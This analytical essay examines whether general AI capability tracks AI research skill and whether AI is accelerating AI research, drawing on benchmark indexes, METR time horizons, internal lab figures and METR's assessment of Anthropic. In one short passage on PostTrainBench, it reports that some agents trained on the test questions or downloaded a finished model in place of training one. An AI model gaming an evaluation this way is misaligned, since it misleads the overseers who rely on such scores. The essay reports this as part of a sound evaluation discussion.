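If the research agents mainly lacked ordinary good judgement, models with more general capability should do better at AI research. One could test for this correlation by ranking a set of models by general capability and by their scores on AI research tasks, then checking how closely the two rankings agree. Walsh's objection implies that they may not agree closely. He might be right about one part of research and wrong about the others, so each part needs its own comparison.

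Almost everything measured about AI models has risen over time, so general capability and research skill could correlate across models even if they were unrelated. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative, as is checking whether research skill improved faster when general progress sped up.

### Measuring general capability

The best-known measure is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It combines scores from many benchmarks, although few models have taken all of them. The method, item response theory, comes from exam design. It gives each model an ability C, gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that

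expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model whose ability is ten points higher should score 73%. On a much harder benchmark, the same ten points might raise the score only from 5% to 12%. A single benchmark is therefore a poor measure of models for which it is very hard or very easy, and combining many benchmarks avoids this problem.

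One number is a fair summary only if benchmark scores tend to rise together, and they mostly do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that one factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores between language models, and three factors for about 97%. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also found a large general factor. The next factor distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from others, a profile typical of Claude models at the time.

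A common factor doesn't prove that a single underlying ability is behind all of a model's scores. Developers usually give a new model more computation, better data and more coding practice all at once, so its scores would rise together even if the skills behind them had little to do with each other. The variation that the common factor doesn't explain can also matter a great deal. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier models "jagged" because they match experts on some hard tasks but fail others that most people find simple.

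The answer also depends on what counts as general capability. OpenAI recently published the loss on a fixed sample of its own code for 13 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that this loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Yet according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching change. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, which affects the indexes but not the loss.

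Anthropic's Jared Kaplan describes the opposite mismatch. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, greatly improved ECI scores but barely changed loss. So predicting text well and making good use of long reasoning seem to be partly separate abilities, and AI research presumably needs both.

A more awkward problem is that the ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. A rise from 150 to 154 is a gain of under 3%, but if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, which would fit the data just as well, the same improvement would be a gain of 8%. Chalmers's strict tracking requires research skill to rise at least in proportion to capability, and proportional increases in ECI scores aren't meaningful.

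This affects an argument by Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he concludes that a moderate rise in the ECI has recently brought a big rise in quality-adjusted AI research labour. He may be right that the link is stronger than he used to think. But whether a rise in the index is "moderate" depends on the units, so this can't confirm the proportionality thesis. Index scores can show whether more capable models are better researchers, but not whether a model twice as capable is twice as good at research.

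### Scores on AI research tasks

OpenAI has an internal test aimed at self-improvement. According to The Decoder, the test's tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and training recipes, running machine learning experiments, and improving another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one generation later, scored 57.9%. Terra and Luna, smaller models in the same family as Sol, scored lower than Sol but higher than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

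A medical test ranks the same five models in the same order. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench Professional, which covers the ways doctors use AI, adjusted so that long answers don't gain an unfair advantage. Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7, Luna 55.7, GPT-5.5 51.8 and GPT-5.4 48.1. Clinical knowledge probably doesn't help much with debugging a training run, so the agreement suggests that a more general ability underlies both results. But five models from one company are a small sample, and the order doesn't hold on every test. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Luna on the original HealthBench, though OpenAI thinks scores there are close to the limit set by noise.

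It is hard to judge a model's research ability from these scores. OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, reached its "High" level of self-improvement capability, which would call for extra precautions. A model can therefore complete well over half of a set of realistic research tasks and still fall short of that level in its developer's judgment.

Sol's work on Luna was also more modest than it first sounded when OpenAI presented it as a sign that an automated researcher was close. OpenAI's Jason Liu later said, in a comment The Decoder added to its article, that most of the configuration already existed because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt that setup to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still called it "a huge deal" because it would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two more weeks. That saved useful time on execution, but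 Luna is a cheaper and weaker model than Sol, not a successor.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much less to copy. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Each agent gets a small base model, one powerful GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark by any method. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger general model released about five months later, averaged 23.2%. Versions post-trained by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

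Agents occasionally beat the developers. On a test of calling software functions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent only needed to do well on one test, while Google had to make a model that was good at many things. Some agents also trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. These agents are now several generations old, so their scores are more useful for comparing them with each other than for judging what agents can do today.

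The timing of progress gives some further support for a link. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's main measure, which relies on software and machine learning tasks, sped up by 40% around October of that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. These accelerations are better evidence of a link than two upward trends alone would be, but their sizes and dates differ considerably, and both measures include a lot of programming.

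### METR's November update

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Skilled people attempt each task first, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI model that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and is inconsistent on the rest.

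Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not always equally difficult to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR did, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption roughly holds outside the two-to-30-minute range, so the pattern within this range can't explain the more recent growth in time horizons.

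By mid-2026 METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to measure the best models, and it warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements on November 20 with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive.

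The update also includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which is real AI research work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR would use a good evaluation, but its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

However, judgement also seems to be better in stronger models, though it started from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently clear the bar without being one that METR wants to use. There are too few judgement tasks to say how fast models are improving.

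### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks contain selected, tidied-up tasks, but OpenAI has also published estimates of how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the November figures. The rates count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
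|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains are 23 and 22 percentage points, so improvement hasn't been confined to short tasks. Differences between kinds of work are larger. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

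Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the other 75% of inference coding tasks as failures. That is too harsh, since some of them may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. OpenAI found in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

The increase since March also doesn't measure improvement in the models alone, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. For example, agents might complete 60% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never get any better. If researchers delegated 26 easy tasks and 74 hard ones in March, the success rate would be 23%. If they had learned by October which tasks agents do well, and delegated 72 easy ones and 28 hard ones, the rate would rise to 46% entirely because of better delegation.

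The bias can also hide real improvement, because researchers who come to trust agents more may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI says researchers have been delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers might also interrupt less often as they get used to the tools. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, and it isn't obvious which of these effects is bigger.

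The comparison between monitoring and serving code has a similar weakness. Monitoring jobs may be easier, and OpenAI's estimates rely on an automated classifier. In the September analysis, the company left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These are probably vaguer tasks, where failures are also harder to notice.

Giving everyone the same task removes the delegation problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is close to the test that *Sustained Strong Recursion* suggested, in which the workers get a sudden boost and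 everything else stays the same. The better general model did speed up the work, but the pilot covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure by timing the script.

Ramez Naam thinks general measures badly overstate how good agents are at real research. Forecasters sometimes convert a model's ECI score into a time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than ECI implied.

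Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its estimates are for people who are new to a project, and METR says they probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Someone at OpenAI who knows the code might finish in an hour what takes an outside contractor a day. Some real tasks also can't be completed, because they are impossible or the researcher changes their mind halfway. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach an 80% success rate, which sharply lowers its time horizon. These effects could easily account for a severalfold difference. They don't obviously explain why the gap is growing, and Naam's explanation, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with mechanical scoring, is plausible.

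It also matters which parts of research people give to agents. Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted its agents' output this way and found that use had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Output is a poor measure of planning, because a decision that sets a team's direction for months might take one sentence. The Decoder reports an apparently opposite figure from Anthropic, which said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This figure has the same defect, because it counts every decision equally even though a few can matter more than all the others.

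### Two tests of research taste

Two tests of research taste from the second half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. A model beat the best human experts by a wide margin in one test, while models did barely better than chance in the other.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and people eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each contestant designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, which separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at carrying them out. The score measures how efficiently a contestant used experimental compute, so one who makes the same progress with half the GPU-hours is twice as efficient.

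Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task. The comparison is demanding because 24 recruited experts took part and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a 2.3-fold lead takes about three and a half months to build, so the best models would have matched the best human attempts only around the middle of 2026.

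In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models a task closer to a research manager's work: choosing the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

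The small number of pairs makes these scores imprecise. Agreement of 60% is about 55 pairs out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If ten models were all guessing, the best of them would reach 55 roughly a third of the time. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large to dismiss as chance. The test has found no improvement in research taste as models become more capable, but these scores don't justify concluding that it is getting worse.

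Human agreement of 77% also means that the labels are far from certain. Suppose each label came from one expert, the human estimate came from another of equal skill, and the two made mistakes independently. Each expert would then be right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. A model could conceivably disagree with the experts because it is right and they are wrong, but nobody has carried out all the proposals to check. METR's staff also found no use for the evaluations that models designed, so there is little reason to assume that the models are right when they disagree with the experts.

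The two results are compatible because the tests differ in what contestants can learn along the way. In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the question. The contestant runs an experiment and uses the result to pick the next one, so a bad first guess wastes some compute but doesn't decide the outcome. In TASTE, the model gets no experimental results. It has to predict from a description whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and the only standard is expert opinion. A model could therefore be excellent at finding the quickest way to answer a question but unable to judge whether the question is worth asking.

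The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues fall in between. The agents had a question and could run experiments, but had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer. They did badly, even though their model, Opus 4.8, was only a little older than Opus 5.5. Choosing experiments efficiently might have helped them, but they would still have needed to recognize that a small test on artificial data was not enough for a paper.

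TASTE gives some support to Walsh's distinction. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world, did no better than chance at choosing between projects, which experienced researchers do fairly well. General capability has apparently not produced this skill so far. But editors, investors and generals need this skill too, so this evidence doesn't show that redesigning minds takes a distinct talent.

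### Why mathematics has moved faster

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics, which is also difficult research, than in AI research. According to Techkoll, OpenAI said in December 2026 that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous claim that a four-dimensional sphere has only one smooth structure. Yet none of the models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval matched SDPO, a training method that combines familiar ideas.

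The usual explanation is that mathematicians can check a proof exactly and with little effort. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its language. Such checks could help during training, because developers can reward a model whenever its answer passes. Newsroom America credits this kind of reinforcement learning with the gains in mathematics and coding. Checks could also help after training, because users can generate many attempts and keep those that pass.

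A low success rate is not a great obstacle when a perfect checker can pick out the right answers. If one attempt in a hundred is right, 300 attempts will include at least one right answer about 95% of the time. But if the checker wrongly passes 5% of the bad attempts, it will pass about three right answers and 15 wrong ones, so five out of six apparent successes are false. Experiments in AI research are more like the second case, since a lucky training run can make a useless method look good. Each attempt also takes far more computation than checking a proof.

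OpenAI's mathematics results from October fit this description. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. A researcher who tried 4,000 new training methods and found that 9% appeared to work would still have a lot of checking to do. However, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that only about 45% of the resulting papers came with computer-checkable code. Models therefore don't need a formal check on every result, although training on checkable problems may have taught them to write better informal proofs.

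Philosophy gives a fairly direct test of the explanation. Like mathematics, it needs no laboratory, so the cost of experiments can't hold models back there, but it has no program that can tell a good argument from a bad one, as mathematics does. If the cost of experiments were the whole reason that AI research lags behind mathematics, models should score philosophical arguments about as well as people do. METR found that they don't. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one kind of task and the standard is again human opinion, but it suggests that the difficulty of checking work holds models back more than the cost of experiments does.

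OpenAI's internal figures fit this pattern less well. Agents succeed at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but at serving-code tasks only 25% of the time. Serving code is relatively easy to check, because an engineer can time it and confirm that the outputs haven't changed, while noticing that a training run is going wrong seems to take more judgement. Easy checking evidently doesn't guarantee a high success rate when the task is hard, or when the relevant code is complicated and isn't public.

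In mathematics, people also help with choosing problems, the stage where models seem weakest. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems that mathematicians had, over many decades, judged interesting and stated precisely. A fairer comparison would ask a model to come up with conjectures that other mathematicians want to work on, and it might do no better at that than at choosing between research proposals.

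General capability indexes have the same bias. They rely mostly on benchmarks that a program can grade, because having experts read every answer from every model would be too expensive. They therefore give a lot of weight to skills that automatic checking helps to train, and very little to choosing research questions. As a result, an index is better at predicting how well the next model will speed up a kernel than how well it will choose research projects.

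## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI models can help build their successors long before any system can improve itself alone, because the companies that build them employ people who can do what the models can't yet do, such as choosing good research projects. People pick the questions and judge the results, while agents write code and monitor training runs, so the next model is ready sooner. If that model is also a better assistant, the one after it is ready sooner still. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this in a risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

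The work that people still do limits the speed-up, by the same arithmetic as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents can do 80 days' worth of it ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days:

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

If agents take over work that used to fill four fifths of a project's time and do it ten times as fast, the whole project runs 3.6 times as fast. The remaining human work then takes 71% of the time, up from a fifth. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. If they learned to do half of the remaining human work as well, also at ten times the speed, the overall speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 5.3. Making them ten times faster again at what they already do would raise it only to 4.8. A laboratory in this position gains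 more from a model with slightly better judgement than from one that codes much faster, and judgement has been models' greatest weakness.

OpenAI expected something similar in September, when it wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI had more computing power by then. The company doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures. They measure activity, and agents can do a lot of work without making the next model arrive any sooner. Finding out whether they do speed up its arrival requires measuring how quickly the models are improving.

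### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines whether AI is speeding up AI research at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

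METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or three times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the team held this view.

The public part of the case is a graph of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the trend was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

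This ratio of slopes depends on whether a point near the top of the scale is worth as much as one lower down, and that depends on what METR assumes about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. The index's lack of a natural zero doesn't affect the ratio. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out this variation because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

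Where the trend is broken can matter even more. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an analysis Anthropic made in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the old trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure depended on about two months of data, so it was not a good guide to long-run growth.

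A single strong model can also make a trend look steeper without a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. But METR also had scores for newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, and these stayed on the steeper line. Mowshowitz says they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The trend could still include both a jump and a steeper slope. When the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph with both, the slope increased by a factor of 1.63. The unreleased models therefore make a lasting acceleration more likely but don't establish its size.

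### A late arrival or a new acceleration

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, makes the more damaging suggestion that Anthropic's recent speedup may have the same cause as OpenAI's a year earlier. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this training. Nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 acceleration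 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace didn't double until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its speed once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as it did at first. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so if Anthropic's doubling had the same cause, coding agents don't explain it either.

This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's, and it also fits the lower figure for all developers. The timing fits less well, since Anthropic was already selling reasoning models in early 2025, though a company can take a while to learn to use a method at scale. METR believes that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but adds that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. A constant slope from 2025 to 2026 can't show whether its cause changed.

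### How METR separated AI from compute

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, and this alone makes them better. But steady growth in compute would contribute equally to the slopes before and after October 2025, so compute can explain the difference between them only if its growth sped up. METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up.

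That left AI assistance, hiring, new ideas and anything else that might have changed. METR had no calculation to rely on here, so it guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace doubled, an 80% share means that without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that METR attributes almost all of the acceleration to AI, which is much stronger than METR's conclusion.

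The staff interviewed had no consensus about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Brinsa quotes a researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Coding skill could plausibly lead to research progress in this way. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, a third favoured a non-AI cause that Anthropic had redacted.

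In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these estimates very little weight, and rightly, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, recalls an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Still, a twelvefold gain in individual work would be consistent with a doubling for the company. If 45% of a project's time was spent waiting for training runs, people who did everything else 12 times as fast would finish the project about twice as fast.

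### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Choosing between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's would require roughly this information. Without it, outsiders can debate the slope of the benchmark trend but can't verify the 80% figure.

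Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is sensible, especially for anyone who thinks the industry is moving too quickly, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

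Some of what METR could disclose shows how much the redactions matter. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

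Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Because the policy compares current progress with the *fastest* earlier rate, a doubling since late 2025 might not reach the threshold if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before then, which METR says is possible.

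Confirmation bias doesn't seem to explain what METR's staff found. Mowshowitz says that the staff had not expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

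In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors. Such AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. For example, agents might do work that would otherwise have needed a thousand extra engineers, while the company progresses no faster than before. Things may also have changed since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of how often Google releases models rather than how much they improve. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but DeepMind's index may not be sensitive enough to show a modest speed-up that began recently.

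DeepMind's result is evidence against any simple link between automated coding and faster progress, since AI writes most of the code at both companies but only Anthropic reports a doubling. Anthropic may use its agents better, or have more of the work that agents are good at. Or agents may have contributed less to its doubling than METR thinks.

OpenAI's November report separates these kinds of evidence. It treats agent use as an input and counts lines of code and experiments as outputs, and it presents OpenAI's own version of the capability index alongside them. At list prices, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report. That increase suggests that researchers find agents useful, but people who don't pay the bill themselves may not be very careful about what they spend. The capability index is also inconclusive on its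 own, because it rises for every reason that models improve, including bigger training runs. At Anthropic, METR could at least compare the index with confidential records of compute.

### From more code to more research

Kwa tried to estimate the speed-up from the other end, starting with code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that research output depends on both kinds of work according to a standard formula from economics:

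output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

If a researcher's productivity grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Extra code adds less and less when researchers have no more time to think about what it is for.

The eightfold rise in code output is also evidence about how strict the bottleneck is. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of human thought, even infinitely fast coding could at most double output, because it would free only the half of a researcher's day spent coding. Since output rose eightfold, either researchers can partly replace thought with code, for example by trying six versions of an idea instead of reasoning about which is best, or a lot of the new code isn't worth much.

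Kwa takes the latter possibility seriously because AI may use more lines to do the same job, and colleagues at METR generate tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. In an older experiment, programmers allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as much code for each task. Dividing by that figure brings Kwa's estimate down to about two. His central estimate is roughly 2.5, but he stresses that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

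A researcher who is 2.5 or 2.8 times as productive doesn't make a laboratory progress that much faster, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour gives 1.77 times the progress. To double progress, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive. Linch makes the same point about the Manhattan Project, arguing that the bomb would not have been ready in half the time if its physicists had thought twice as fast.

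Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula to dispute METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a laboratory also uses chips to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them. When labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. If METR is right that a fifth of the acceleration came from other causes, labour accounts for 55% of the remaining four-fifths, or 44% of the total. Tadepalli's estimate is also less than half.

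Whether to count the extra chips as part of AI's contribution is partly an accounting choice, since the company might not have bought them without the AI. The distinction still matters in practice, because a feedback loop that needs new chips in every round can run only as fast as chip factories and budgets allow, and a government could slow it by restricting research compute. Tadepalli favours that kind of regulation. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The check might have helped show how much compute went into making models more capable.

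### Whether compute is a hard limit

In Greenblatt's formula, the compute bottleneck is fairly mild, because more labour always helps. A stricter view is that a fixed part of every project is spent waiting for experiments. The two views can be almost impossible to tell apart at first. The table compares Greenblatt's formula, holding compute constant, with the earlier example in which a fifth of the work can't go any faster.

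| Speed-up of the research work | Progress under Greenblatt's formula | Progress with a fixed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 44.7 | 5.0 |

Both would fit a laboratory whose researchers were ten times as productive, but one allows progress to become dozens of times faster and the other never allows more than five times faster. Data from 2026 can't show which is right, however good METR's access is, because the difference appears only beyond that tenfold gain, which no laboratory has clearly passed.

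Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace compute with research staff, or the reverse, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In the basic model, labour and compute were good substitutes, so abundant AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In another version, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Labour and compute then became complements, and a shortage of chips would limit progress. The same data therefore supported opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

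Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks they largely can. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that very capable researchers would choose their experiments better and learn more from each. TasteVal gives this some support, since Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more than twice as efficiently as the best human attempts. But the speedruns repeatedly face the difficulty that a method that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one, and researchers can't find that out by thinking harder about the tiny model.

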